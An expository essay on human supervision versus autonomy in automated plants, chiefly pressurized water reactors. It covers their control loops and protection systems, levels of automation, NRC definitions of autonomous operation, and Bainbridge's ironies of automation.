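# Human supervision and autonomy in automated plants: when the operator is a stopgap

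## What operators do in an automated plant

In an automated industrial plant, equipment carries out the normal control tasks, while people remain responsible for some faults and some decisions. Most large power stations, refineries and chemical works are automated in this way. Their operators watch the plant from a control room and take control when something goes wrong, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. In power generation, according to Cummings and Thornburg's *Paying Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, the automation adjusts the plant from minute to minute, and the operator monitors it and steps in to answer an alarm, manage a start-up or deal with abnormal conditions.

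People disagree about why automated plants still have operators. Some see the operator as a stopgap, needed only until the equipment can handle every fault by itself, as it would in an autonomous plant. Others see a person in the control room as a permanent safeguard, worth having however good the equipment becomes. Judging between these views requires knowing what the equipment does and what it leaves to the operator. Nuclear power stations are a convenient example because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, publishes its training manuals.

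### The loops that run the plant

The manuals describe a large Westinghouse pressurized water reactor. The NRC's *Introduction to Pressurized Water Reactor Generating Systems* describes two water circuits in such a plant. In the primary circuit, four loops of pipe carry water through the reactor at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling freely. Each loop passes through a steam generator, a tall vessel full of tubes, where the hot water heats the water in the secondary circuit. The secondary water boils, the steam turns the turbine and condenses, and feedwater pumps return the water to the steam generators.

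Pressure, water level and temperature have to stay within narrow limits. A feedback loop controls each one by measuring it, comparing the reading with a desired value (the setpoint), and adjusting a valve, heater or control rod to reduce the difference.

Pressure is the simplest case. A tank called the pressurizer, part water and part steam, sits on the primary circuit. Electric heaters boil some of its water and raise the pressure, and a spray of cooler water condenses some of its steam and lowers it. The normal setpoint is 2,235 pounds per square inch (psi), about 150 times atmospheric pressure. According to the NRC's *Pressurizer Pressure Control System*, the controller's output depends on how large the error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. The further the pressure strays, the stronger the response:

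| Pressure (psi) | What happens | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Still rising past 2,385 | Spring-loaded safety valves open | Mechanical protection |
| 2,385 | Reactor shuts down | Protection system |
| 2,335 | Relief valves open | Control |
| 2,260 to 2,310 | Spray valves open, from a crack to fully | Control |
| 2,235 | Normal operation | Control |
| 2,210 | Backup heaters switch on | Control |
| 1,865 | Reactor shuts down | Protection system |
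| 1,807 | Emergency injection of water starts | Protection system |

Water level in the steam generators is harder to control. When the turbine draws more steam, the water in the vessel swells and the measured level rises, although the vessel now needs more water. A controller that acted on level alone would cut the supply just when it should increase. The NRC's *Steam Generator Water Level Control System* describes a loop that also measures the steam leaving and the feedwater arriving. The loop delays the level signal so that the mismatch between those flows governs the supply until the swelling has passed. It works automatically only between 15 and 100 percent of full power, so the crew has to control the level during part of every start-up.

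The plant controls temperature mainly with control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the nuclear reaction. The rods move in or out until the coolant temperature suits the turbine's load. They can follow a load change of 5 percent a minute, or a sudden step of 10 percent. If the load drops faster than the rods can follow, twelve steam dump valves open in groups of three and send the surplus steam past the turbine to the condenser.

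Automatic sequences handle jobs with many steps in a fixed order. A modern gas turbine can complete most of its start-up on a single command. In the Westinghouse plant, only parts of the work are automated. During start-up, the steam dumps take the steam before the generator is connected to the grid, and they close as the turbine takes over. But an operator chooses the steam pressure and has to switch off the low-power shutdown limits as the reactor's power rises past them.

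### Alarms and the protection system

An alarm alerts the operator that a reading has left its normal range, but it doesn't change anything in the plant. The operator then follows a written procedure or works out what is wrong.

The protection system doesn't need such a person. It is separate from the control loops, and its main job is to shut the reactor down automatically when a reading crosses a limit, which engineers call a trip. Magnetic coils hold the control rods out of the core. When the system opens either of two breakers, the coils lose their current and the rods drop in. Loss of power to the logic has the same effect, so the most likely electrical fault shuts the reactor down instead of leaving it unprotected. For most limits, a trip requires agreement between sensors, commonly two out of four, and two independent sets of circuits check for it. An operator can use a knob to set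 the pressure setpoint anywhere from 1,700 to 2,500 psi without changing the trip limits.

This separation matters because a control loop acts on its sensor's reading even when that reading is wrong. Instructors recorded faults on the Trojan plant's training simulator for the NRC's *Westinghouse Four-Loop Design Transients*. In one run, a level sensor failed, reading far too low, so the loop fully opened the feedwater valve and overfilled a steam generator that had been at its proper level. Two healthy sensors then read above the high limit, which tripped the turbine and with it the reactor. When a flow sensor failed, the level rose for a while, but the level signal outweighed the false flow reading and the plant returned to its setpoint without a trip. The manual warns against applying the recorded curves to any operating plant, since small differences in settings can change the outcome.

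If a pipe breaks, stopping the reactor is not enough, so the protection system also starts a sequence of nine emergency actions, including pumping borated water into the primary circuit, sealing the containment building and starting the diesel generators. The crew usually cannot interrupt this sequence for the first minute. The NRC manual explains that someone might otherwise cancel a genuine emergency signal by mistake, and that a half-finished sequence could leave the valves in "bewildering arrangements".

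Engineers protect a plant with several independent layers, so that no single failure causes an accident, and call this defence in depth. The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021) takes a five-layer version from industry guidance. The plant should prevent abnormal operation, control it when it occurs, control the accidents its designers planned for, limit the consequences of worse ones, and protect people off the site. The paper counts operators as contributors to this defence, but repeats the industry's caution against relying on any one feature across all the layers, or too heavily on human action.

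### What happens when a feedwater pump stops

In the simulator run, one of two main feedwater pumps stops while the reactor is at full power, and the remaining pump speeds up. The turbine controls cut the generator's load by 2 percent a second until it is below 60 percent. The control rods drive in at top speed, but the reactor cannot reduce power as fast as the turbine, so the steam dumps open after about half a minute to remove the excess heat. They close gradually as the temperature falls. The reactor does not trip, and the manual lists no human action.

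The crew's first duty is to check that the automatic actions have happened. *JPM Sim-e*, a study page for reactor operators, describes an exercise in which the automatic load reduction fails to start and the rods fail to move. The trainee has to notice both failures, reduce turbine load manually at 15 percent a minute to 66 percent, and insert the rods manually.

In actual plants, sometimes the operators shut the reactor down and sometimes it trips automatically. On 3 August 2026 a feedwater pump tripped at Millstone 2 in Connecticut, a reactor from a different manufacturer, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand from full power. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 04, 2026* (2026) records an uncomplicated shutdown, after which the auxiliary feedwater system, a backup set of pumps, started automatically. It does not record whether the reactor would have tripped automatically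 had the crew waited, so the event does not prove that manual action was necessary. At Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, both main pumps failed together and the turbine and reactor tripped automatically, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 13, 2025* (2025). The NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 19, 2025* (2025) describes a fault in the level loop itself at Farley 2, where a feedwater control malfunction let the water fall until the low-level limit tripped the reactor.

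After the trip, operators have to do some tasks that the automation does not. In another of the simulator runs, the auxiliary pumps kept delivering their full flow while the shut-down reactor gave off less and less heat, so the coolant grew colder. The NRC instructors note that someone has to throttle the flow at this point; otherwise the falling temperature lowers the pressure until the emergency injection starts unnecessarily.

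### Why a reactor cannot simply stop

The auxiliary pumps have to run because a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends. Splitting uranium leaves radioactive fragments that release heat as they decay, and the control rods can't stop this. The decay heat is typically around 6 percent of full output just after shutdown and falls to about 1 percent over the following hours. In a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1 percent is still 30 megawatts, enough to damage the fuel if the cooling stops for long.

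In this design, the heat normally leaves through the steam generators, so they need water even in an emergency. Training slides titled *Auxiliary Feedwater System* list two electric pumps and one steam-driven pump to supply it.

A gas turbine burns its fuel as the fuel arrives, so closing the fuel valve puts out the flame. While the hot rotor cools, it still needs oil in its bearings and must be turned slowly. Otherwise it may bend, but the loss is then limited to an expensive machine.

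How easily a plant can be left unattended depends on how close a trip brings it to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without harm and without further action. A gas turbine is close to a safe state as soon as it trips. After Millstone 2 and Watts Bar 2 tripped, they were in hot standby, with the reaction stopped but the coolant still hot and pumps and valves still operating to remove heat. For such a reactor to be left unattended, its designer has to provide for hours or days of cooling as well as for the shutdown.

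### What remains for the crew

Operators spend most of a shift watching, and much of that is checking that automatic equipment has worked correctly. They begin diagnosing when the readings look wrong. In an NRC examination scenario, a single pressure transmitter at the feedwater pumps fails, and the crew sees level alarms from several steam generators. The crew in the same scenario divides the work of responding to an oil temperature alarm from an emergency diesel generator. The operator at the panel follows the alarm procedure, a field operator goes to read the temperature at the generator, and the supervisor decides whether the generator still counts as available.

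That last decision is typical of maintenance work. Equipment is always going out of service for tests and repairs, so someone has to know at all times which backups are available. When a pressure sensor fails or needs testing, an operator switches the control loop to another working sensor. Operators take over from the automation less often. In another NRC examination task, the crew works down a list of actions that should have occurred automatically, finds that no high-pressure injection pump is running, and has to start one by hand. Operators do the most manual work when starting up and shutting down the plant.

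### How people and machines came to divide the work

Function allocation is the engineering term for dividing tasks between people and machines. In its best-known text, a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each does better. He judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, long-term memory, inductive reasoning and judgement. He judged machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, repetitive work, deduction and computation, and handling many operations at once.

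*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, a review by NRC staff (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), points out that Fitts's list compares people with machines but offers no method for designing a plant. Designers in the 1960s and 1970s built more structured procedures on the list, most of which depended on expert judgement, and the NRC compiled these in two 1983 reports. One of the reports already remarked that technology had turned the human from a "continuous control element" into a supervisor. The NRC's current guidance on function allocation, from 2012, still rests mainly on that work, although machines now match or beat people at some of the tasks Fitts listed as human strengths.

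Many designers have followed a cruder rule, automating whatever the technology and budget allowed and leaving the rest to the operator. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge criticised this habit in 1983. The plant described above shows some signs of it. When a steam generator tube breaks, primary water leaks into the secondary circuit. The protection system will probably trip the reactor, and natural circulation moves cooling water over the fuel without operator action. But an operator must still work quickly through a written procedure to isolate the damaged steam generator, stopping its feedwater, closing its steam valve and drains, and sending the auxiliary feedwater to the other three. Fitts's list would have assigned this fast, scripted work to a machine, and Dickerson and colleagues observe that automating it could free the operator for decisions.

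Other tasks stay with people by choice. US rules, for example, require a licensed operator at the controls of a running power reactor. The research literature also favours leaving some work to people. Dickerson and colleagues selected 123 sources from 8,729 search results and from reference lists. Nearly all of the sources that discussed keeping the operator involved recommended leaving decisions to people, and most recommended a moderate degree of automation, in which the machine waits for a person's approval or allows time for a veto. Many advised against automating every task that could be automated, because operators with too little to do lose their skills and their understanding of what the plant is doing. About two-fifths of the 123 sources offered purely descriptive schemes, with no measurements to support the division of tasks, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the number of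 sources suggests. Where designers have followed the advice, an operator may be doing a job that the equipment could have done, so leaving a job to an operator does not by itself show that the automation fell short.

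## The difference between automated and autonomous

The Westinghouse plant can handle the loss of a feedwater pump by itself, but it is still only automated, because it depends on its crew to handle other faults, such as a broken steam generator tube. An autonomous plant would have to handle those faults too.

In January 2024 the NRC staff set out the distinction in SECY-24-0008, a paper for the agency's commissioners. It concerns microreactors, very small reactors that developers hope to build in factories and run with few or no staff on site. The staff call a task automated when technology performs it without continuous operator input. They take their definition of an autonomous system from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. Such a system does its job independently of the operator, performs well for extended periods under significant uncertainty with little or no communication,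 and compensates for failures, "all without external intervention". The NRC's *Microreactor Activities Integration Tables* (2025) apply this definition to a whole plant, which must be able both to operate and to fulfil its safety functions under those conditions.

By these definitions, automation describes individual tasks, while autonomy describes the plant as a whole. A designer can automate every task on a list, and the plant will still need people if a fault can arise that the list does not cover.

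The definition of autonomy does not specify how long a plant must operate without human help or under what conditions. No plant can cope with every failure forever, since fuel runs out and pumps wear out, so calling a plant autonomous means little without those limits. The NRC staff acknowledge that the nuclear industry has no commonly accepted definition of autonomous operation. A designer may use the phrase for a plant without artificial intelligence, while a listener assumes the plant must have some.

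The terms "remote operation" and "unattended operation" describe where the people are. In remote operation, operators receive information and send control signals from outside the site, perhaps for several plants at once, so humans are still in control. In unattended operation, the plant runs for a permitted period with nobody at the controls, on the site or elsewhere. An unattended plant need not be autonomous, because the permission may be based on the assumption that someone will come when an alarm sounds.

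### Clever controllers and simple plants

Engineers who design control systems often define autonomy by what the controller can do. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, calls a system autonomous if it judges the situation and reaches a decision, and automated if it carries out the task that follows from a decision. In a power plant, much of this judgement is diagnosis. A slow fault calls for maintenance or reduced output, while a fast one calls for a control action or a change of equipment to avoid a shutdown. Once the machine has identified the fault, it can select the procedure, which an operator does at present.

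Wood, Upadhyaya and Floyd (2017), in *An autonomous control framework for advanced reactors*, describe what an autonomous controller would do when a sensor fails. An automated loop acts on the false reading, as the level loop did in the Trojan simulator. An autonomous controller would detect that duplicate sensors disagreed, or that the reading didn't match a value calculated from other measurements. It would then switch to a working sensor, or use a different measurement, such as neutron flux instead of temperature, to gauge the reactor's power. If the equipment that moves the control rods became sluggish, the controller could regulate power by changing how fast the coolant removes heat, and so rely less on the failing equipment.

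Wood and colleagues treat autonomy as a spectrum with ordinary automated control at the low end. At a minimum, they want a plant to switch between its normal operating modes by itself, with protective action available if it cannot reach the intended conditions. Ramuhalli and Cetiner (2019), in *Concepts for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors*, similarly require a system to be aware of its own state and its surroundings, adapt to new conditions and make decisions. They note that greater autonomy makes machine errors more likely and more consequential, and can leave people less opportunity to intervene.

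Wood and colleagues reported in 2017 that nobody had yet built autonomous control into an operating nuclear power plant. They recommended only a modest step beyond automatic control for the first small reactors. When the NRC staff looked abroad in 2021 for an autonomous power reactor to study, they found none. The closest example was SLOWPOKE-2, a tiny Canadian research reactor licensed to run unattended.

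The NRC staff reject the assumption, shared by all these accounts, that a more autonomous plant has a more capable controller. They argue that a plant might be autonomous because it is simple. Inherent safety removes a hazard through the choice of materials and design, and passive safety relies on natural forces or stored energy. Both leave less for people or computers to do. The staff acknowledge that their view conflicts with the usual rankings, which treat autonomy as a very high degree of automation.

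Rosenthal, Yarosh and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had worked out a design of this kind in 1960. *The Feasibility of an Unattended Nuclear Power Plant* considers a plant that would supply one megawatt of electricity for a year with nobody present. People outside would know only that the power was still arriving. The engineers chose a pressurized water reactor, hermetically sealed both water circuits, and removed every control system except the turbine governor.

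Their reason was arithmetical. If the failure of any one part stops the plant, the chance that the plant lasts a year is the product of the chances for all its parts:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The engineers wanted nine in ten such plants to survive the year, so *P* had to be 0.9. Ten parts with a reliability of 0.99 each barely achieve that, and with 50 parts the average has to be 0.998. Existing equipment was far less reliable. The SM-1, a small reactor already in service, had needed 300 replacement vacuum tubes for its control system in its first year. From the records of conventional turbine-generators, the engineers estimated that only 5 in 100 could run for a year without a stop, or about 60 in 100 if designers could eliminate the need to replace the generator brushes and repack the admission valves. Spare parts were not a sure remedy, since the device that switches to the spare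 can also fail, and often the best solution was to eliminate the need for the unreliable component.

Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that such a plant was feasible within about four years. It would hardly count as autonomous under Argonne's definition, because it would exercise almost no judgement. It could qualify under the NRC's definition if it stayed safe as well as running, although it would deal with failures mainly by having few parts that could fail. The NRC's definition is better for deciding whether a plant still needs operators, because it concerns whether the plant copes, which it could do through a clever controller or a simple design.

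### Levels of automation

Engineers often place automation on a numbered scale. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave a later version, which runs roughly as follows:

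| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
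| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The level of automation can differ between functions in the same plant. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. An alarm system, for example, gathers readings without human help but leaves the choice of action entirely to the operator.

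For nuclear plants, the NRC's guidelines for reviewing control-room designs, known as NUREG-0700, use five levels. The NRC staff reproduce them with the tasks that remain for people:

| Level | The automation | The operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | Does nothing | Perform all tasks |
| 2. Shared operation | Performs some tasks | Perform the other tasks |
| 3. Operation by consent | Acts when operators direct it to | Watch closely, approve actions and may intervene |
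| 4. Operation by exception | Acts by itself except in particular situations | Approve critical decisions and may intervene |
| 5. Autonomous operation | Acts by itself; operators cannot normally disable it, but may start it | Monitor, and act as backup "if necessary, feasible, and permitted" |

Even plants at the top level of the scale have operators, but the scale does not measure how much a plant depends on them. The same description fits both a plant that would come to harm without human backup and one that would run just as well without it.

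Equipment in plants that nobody considers autonomous can also come close to the fifth level. The Westinghouse plant has a full crew, but its emergency sequence starts by itself, and operators usually cannot interrupt it at first.

Level 10 on the older scale excludes people only from making decisions. A computer could make every decision at that level for a week and then be unable to continue when its main sensor failed. Neither scale specifies how long the system must operate, which faults it must handle or what condition it must leave the plant in.

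Some engineers have dealt with part of this problem by rating supervision separately from autonomy. The Alliance for Coastal Technologies' *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report* distinguishes attended, monitored and independent operation of robotic vessels. In attended operation, vigilant watchkeepers supervise the vessel continuously and stand ready to act. A remotely piloted boat is always attended, but boats at other levels of autonomy need not be. Their owners choose the level of supervision based on the surroundings and the risk they will tolerate.

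The same separation is useful for plants, because people may supervise a plant that could run without them. In 2022 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, opposed unsupervised operation of reactors, however automated they were. The NRC staff think the commissioners may have to decide whether to require human oversight even where safety doesn't depend on it, for instance to maintain public confidence. A reactor under such a rule would have an operator but might still be autonomous.

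### Taking the people away

A thought experiment is more informative about a plant's autonomy than a level of automation. If the operators left, the communication lines went dead and nobody came to help, how long would the plant cope, through which faults, and in what state would it end up?

How long a plant can run without people may depend on a battery, a water tank, a load of fuel or a bearing that needs grease. An hour is enough to let an operator leave the room, whereas the Oak Ridge engineers wanted a year. Any claim of autonomy also has to list the faults the plant can handle, such as a failed sensor, the loss of the grid, a pipe break or a fire, because a week of unattended running without faults is very little evidence that it can handle them. At the end of the period, the plant may be running normally, running at reduced output, in a safe state or in need of rescue.

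An autonomous plant must also run without maintenance crews and remote operators, since both are forms of human help. A plant that needs a technician every six months can be autonomous between visits, as long as its designer states that interval as a condition.

The answers also depend on whether the plant has to stay safe or keep producing. Ramuhalli and Cetiner treat these as separate missions. For a reactor, safety means keeping the chain reaction under control and removing the heat. The other mission, which they call operability, means meeting a demand that changes over time, for example by following the electrical load or switching between electricity and industrial heat.

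The two missions can conflict, most obviously over automatic shutdowns. Rosenthal and colleagues counted any interruption of the electricity within the year as a failure, whatever the reason. For them a circuit breaker that stopped a pump was as bad as a pump with burnt-out windings, so they regarded overload protection as undesirable. An engineer who put safety first would accept some unnecessary stops. None of their sixteen requirements specified a safe state for a failed plant. The closest they came was to assume that the plant would be away from populous areas and have adequate cooling.

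Wood and colleagues propose a compromise: a limitation system that would reduce the reactor to a safe low power before conditions triggered a trip. They are concerned with small, isolated grids, where a reactor may be what keeps the whole supply stable. They also point out that a highly reliable control system has limited value if it needs immediate human help, or a shutdown, whenever another part of the plant deteriorates.

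### Some hard cases

A combined-cycle gas plant burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for another. If its control room were empty, the plant would probably keep running at its set output until a reading crossed a limit, then shut down automatically. The turbines may be damaged as they cool, but after most faults the plant stops without endangering anyone. It then stays shut down because someone normally has to find the cause before restarting it. The plant is therefore nearly autonomous in safety but still depends heavily on people to keep producing electricity.

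The large reactor also produces electricity by itself until a serious fault occurs, but after a trip its crew must adjust the cooling to remove decay heat. The NRC staff note that the owners of large water-cooled reactors have historically relied on people for certain time-critical actions in their accident analyses. Those plants are automated but not autonomous, because their owners' own safety cases depend on these credited operator actions. The reactor can handle many individual faults without operators for a while, and the regulator must decide how long it should be able to do so.

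A conveyor belt that halts whenever a reading seems wrong may be safe indefinitely, but it produces nothing after its first fault. It is not autonomous under the NRC's definition, because it does not compensate for failures and keep running. A lift that halts in the same way can trap its passengers, so even its safety depends on someone coming to let them out. A power station that is a remote town's only supply may itself be safe when it stops, but the loss of power endangers patients in the town's hospital.

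Many hydroelectric stations have no one in the building because operators in a distant centre start and stop the turbines. Two such stations with the same operator can still differ in autonomy, and the difference shows when the link to the centre is cut. The turbines may continue at their last setting or shut down, but the river keeps flowing in. If the turbines stop and the water can spill over a fixed crest, the station can probably be left unattended until the link is restored. If the water can escape only through gates that need a command, the level behind the dam rises until someone gets there.

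The NRC staff see a similar difficulty with remote reactors. Remote operators cannot hear noises, feel vibrations or go and look when instruments fail, as operators on the site can, and they cannot work equipment locally if a command has no effect. The designer must therefore either provide very high assurance that they can perform the necessary actions from a distance or make those actions unnecessary. Because the link to the reactor may fail, the staff suggest that remote reactors may have to meet criteria like those for a self-reliant-mitigation facility, a proposed class of plant that does not count on human action to limit accidents. On this reasoning, a reactor under remote human control may still need to be autonomous in safety to be licensed.

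The most confusing case is a load-following reactor, whose output varies to match demand on the grid. The NRC staff describe two ways of doing this. The grid's control centre can ask the plant's operators to change the output, or its dispatcher can change the output directly, which changes the reactor's power. France allows direct control by the dispatcher, but the United States does not. US federal law requires a licence for anyone who operates a reactor's controls, which the NRC's regulations define as apparatus that directly affects the reactor's power or reactivity. An unlicensed dispatcher therefore may not operate them, even remotely.

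The dispatcher sets only the plant's electrical output and need know nothing about the state of the core, whereas a remote operator would supervise the reactor and the rest of the plant. If the dispatcher vanished, a suitably designed plant could hold its last output. The plant's own operators are harder to do without, because somebody or something must be able to refuse a request. The NRC staff insist on this wherever a change would break the plant's operating limits or make it unsafe, whether a person or a machine is controlling the reactor. In an autonomous plant, the equipment would have to be able to refuse, as the operators can in a conventional plant. A dispatcher's ability to raise and lower a reactor's power therefore shows only that the plant has automated one task.

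### Learning and choosing goals

The word autonomous often also implies an ability to learn. Wood and colleagues write that full autonomy involves "learning, evolving, and strategizing" without human supervision. Ramuhalli and Cetiner, however, require a fully autonomous system to make the same decision whenever it receives the same inputs, whatever the algorithm's internal state or memory. They also want engineers to be able to test the decisions thoroughly. A controller that kept learning in service would have trouble meeting either requirement.

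The removal test does not depend on whether a plant can learn. The 1960 Oak Ridge plant would have run alone for a year without learning anything, while a controller that retunes itself as equipment ages can work in a plant with a full crew. "Adaptive automation", which the NRC staff have considered, requires an operator because it shifts tasks between the person and the machine as the situation changes.

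Artificial intelligence in the controls doesn't make a plant autonomous either. Puisa, Artioli and Nelson (2025), engineers at the consultancy Mott MacDonald, expect AI to take on more responsibility in nuclear control systems while a person remains able to take over, but they don't expect fully autonomous control soon. The NRC staff think AI adds the possibility that automation will take actions nobody assumed when the plant was designed and licensed. They also report that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's trade association, expects the first microreactors to follow grid demand automatically, probably without AI.

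The other ability is choosing one's own goals, which is what people usually mean by the autonomy of a person or a country. Engineers don't require this of an autonomous plant. In the control scheme that Wood and colleagues describe for plants with several reactors, the machine handles normal control and responds to abnormal events and faults, while a human keeps final authority over decisions and goals. Ramuhalli and Cetiner likewise require an autonomous system to accept an operator's commands. An owner can tell a plant how much electricity to make, or to stop, and the plant is still autonomous as long as it can also manage without instructions.

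## The argument that supervision is a stopgap

Few plants can manage by themselves for long, so their owners keep operators on shift to deal with what the equipment cannot. Critics of this arrangement think it works less and less well as the equipment improves. Their argument runs in five steps:

1. Owners keep operators in automated plants because the automation cannot handle some cases.
2. As engineers improve the automation, those cases become rarer and harder.
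3. People who mostly watch become worse at noticing such cases and at handling them.
4. Supervision therefore gives less protection just as the plant comes to rely on it more.
5. So the lasting remedy is either a plant that does not need the supervisor or one that gives the person real work.

Better automation leaves fewer faults for the operator to handle, and the plant relies on the operator more only in the sense that nothing else in it can handle those that remain. The plant may still become safer overall if these faults become rare faster than the operator's skill declines, so the argument is not a case against automation.

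Steps 1 to 3 are claims about plants and people, and evidence could overturn any of them. If they are true, step 4 follows. Step 5 also assumes that training and better equipment cannot restore the operator's ability, and that engineers can build one of the two alternatives. An owner could accept every step and still employ operators permanently, as long as they had real work to do, so anyone who calls the operator a stopgap must also believe that a plant can eventually do without one.

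### What happens to people who watch

Bainbridge set out most of this reasoning in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She began with a 1975 remark by Bibby and colleagues that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people "for supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement". She went further and suggested that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. She called this an irony because a designer would expect the opposite.

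A designer who regards operators as unreliable may try to eliminate them. But designers also make errors, and Lisanne Bainbridge thought in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that these could be a major source of operating problems. She gave no figures because, she said, people who had collected them were reluctant to publish data that were hard to interpret. The operator is also left with whatever tasks nobody can automate. These form an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to how anyone will do them.

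One of those jobs is taking over by hand when the automation fails. Bainbridge cited studies in which process operators moved a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators moved it smoothly with very few adjustments, while beginners sent it swinging above and below the target. She argued that an expert who has only been watching may slip back to the beginner's level, losing the sense of how far to move a control and when. Such an operator cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own last adjustment. However, the studies compared beginners with experts, and she cited none that measured the decline.

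Automation also weakens operators' ability to diagnose faults. To handle an unfamiliar fault, an operator has to reason from knowledge of how the process behaves, and people acquire and keep that knowledge by using it. Classroom teaching does not last without practice. In 1983 the people watching automated plants had often run plants by hand earlier in their careers, and some observers worried that the next generation would never acquire the skills those plants depended on.

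Someone controlling a process carries a mental picture of what it is doing and what it will do next, and even a skilled operator needs time to build one. Operators of manual plants would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to do so. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act without this picture.

Bainbridge thought that monitoring itself was beyond human ability. She wrote that in experiments on sustained attention, even a highly motivated person could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. And if engineers installed a computer because it processes more information faster than a person can, the operator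 cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Supervising an automated plant is also a bad job because it is boring but carries heavy responsibility. In "Ironies of Automation," Lisanne Bainbridge mentions one plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

### Keeping operators capable

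Bainbridge did not conclude that operators should go. She looked for ways to make their job possible, and her advice depended on how much time a failure allows:

| Situation | Her advice |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can be left for several minutes | The operator can work out what is happening and shut down by hand |
| There is less time than that | Operators learn set responses by frequent practice on a realistic simulator; machines take any actions that people have no time for |
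| Failure comes within seconds and without warning | Provide a reliable automatic response at any cost; if that is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable, do not build the plant |

Her example of a plant with the fastest kind of failure was a pressurized water reactor. Her advice for such failures comes close to the stopgap argument, because it doesn't rely on the operator to act in time. For slower failures, she wanted to keep operators in practice. She suggested that they control the plant by hand briefly in each shift or, if that was impossible, train on a simulator. She wanted alarms that would lead them to the right part of the plant and, if necessary, more alarms to show when the first ones had failed. She also wanted the controls to report unusual movements, because a loop that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can control it. She concluded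 that the plants that hardly ever need their operators may have to spend the most on training them.

She also wanted computers to support people who still made decisions, for instance by suggesting causes, catching errors or taking over some tasks when the workload rose. She expected that people would always play a substantial part in automated systems, for reasons other than efficiency. Some operations are not worth the cost of automating, and the public may refuse to accept a dangerous plant with no people in it.

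### Whether automation leaves people less to do

Public acceptance is also an objection to step 1, since an owner may keep operators to reassure the neighbours even if the automation needs no help. A defender can limit the argument to plants whose owners rely on operators to catch faults. At other plants, the operators' loss of skill does not harm safety, although neighbours who knew about it might be less reassured.

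The claim that hard cases become rarer also has critics. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that designers can only imagine how people will work, and that real work always turns out differently. People close the gap by adapting, which makes their variability an "indispensable asset" rather than the defect engineers often take it for. New equipment creates new gaps. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams using new monitors for patients on heart-lung bypass. Before each operation, technicians plugged in, labelled and zeroed the sensors, then rearranged the display so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so regularly that the rearranged display became known as the normal screen. If automation keeps creating work of this sort, people will still have work to do.

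But those teams handled the equipment before every operation, so they stayed in practice. The example shows the value of people who adapt while they work, but is poor evidence about people who watch a steady process for months. Step 2 fits a settled plant with constant output much better than it fits an operating theatre with new monitors. Hollnagel and Dekker add that no system could function without human variability. That claim is too strong if it means that every system needs people on shift, since the SLOWPOKE-2 research reactor can run without them. The reactor is an easy case, though, because its nominal power is only 20 kilowatts, according to NRC staff.

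Their warning about substitution is harder to answer. Designers often assume they can replace a person with a machine and leave everything else unchanged, but this is true only where the parts of a system do not interact. An engineer who removes an operator therefore has to find out everything the operator was doing, including work that nobody wrote down.

### Whether better displays and training can repair supervision

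In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear* (2026), Morrow and Hughes Green, psychologists at the NRC, accept that watching erodes skill but think the damage can be repaired. They describe much the same problem that Bainbridge did 43 years earlier: long periods of low engagement, sudden bursts of mental work and skills that operators seldom use. They expect the pattern to be more pronounced in advanced reactors than in existing plants. They write that the human role is evolving and not disappearing, and they propose displays that make the automation's intentions clear, realistic simulation and regular practice for rare events.

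They report no measurements of how far these remedies restore an operator's performance, and Bainbridge had already seen limits to each. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for such faults can teach only general strategies. Operators will not watch a better display any more closely if the computer behind it almost never fails. Adding artificial failures to keep them alert would destroy their trust in the computer. Written procedures cannot cover every case, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then count on them to provide intelligence.

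Shared control looks more promising because the person keeps working, but the early results were mixed. In experiments that Bainbridge cited, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, computer help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. When shared control succeeds, the operator still has a real job, which step 5 allows. Its success would count against removing operators but not against the rest of the argument.

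Designers can also try to make takeovers easier, although experts disagree about how. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because people have trouble noticing a gradual decline. *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), by an expert group at the International Atomic Energy Agency, recommended gradual failure so that operators would not suddenly have to take over a task they had rarely practised. Designers can partly satisfy both recommendations by warning operators immediately and making the effects of a failure develop slowly.

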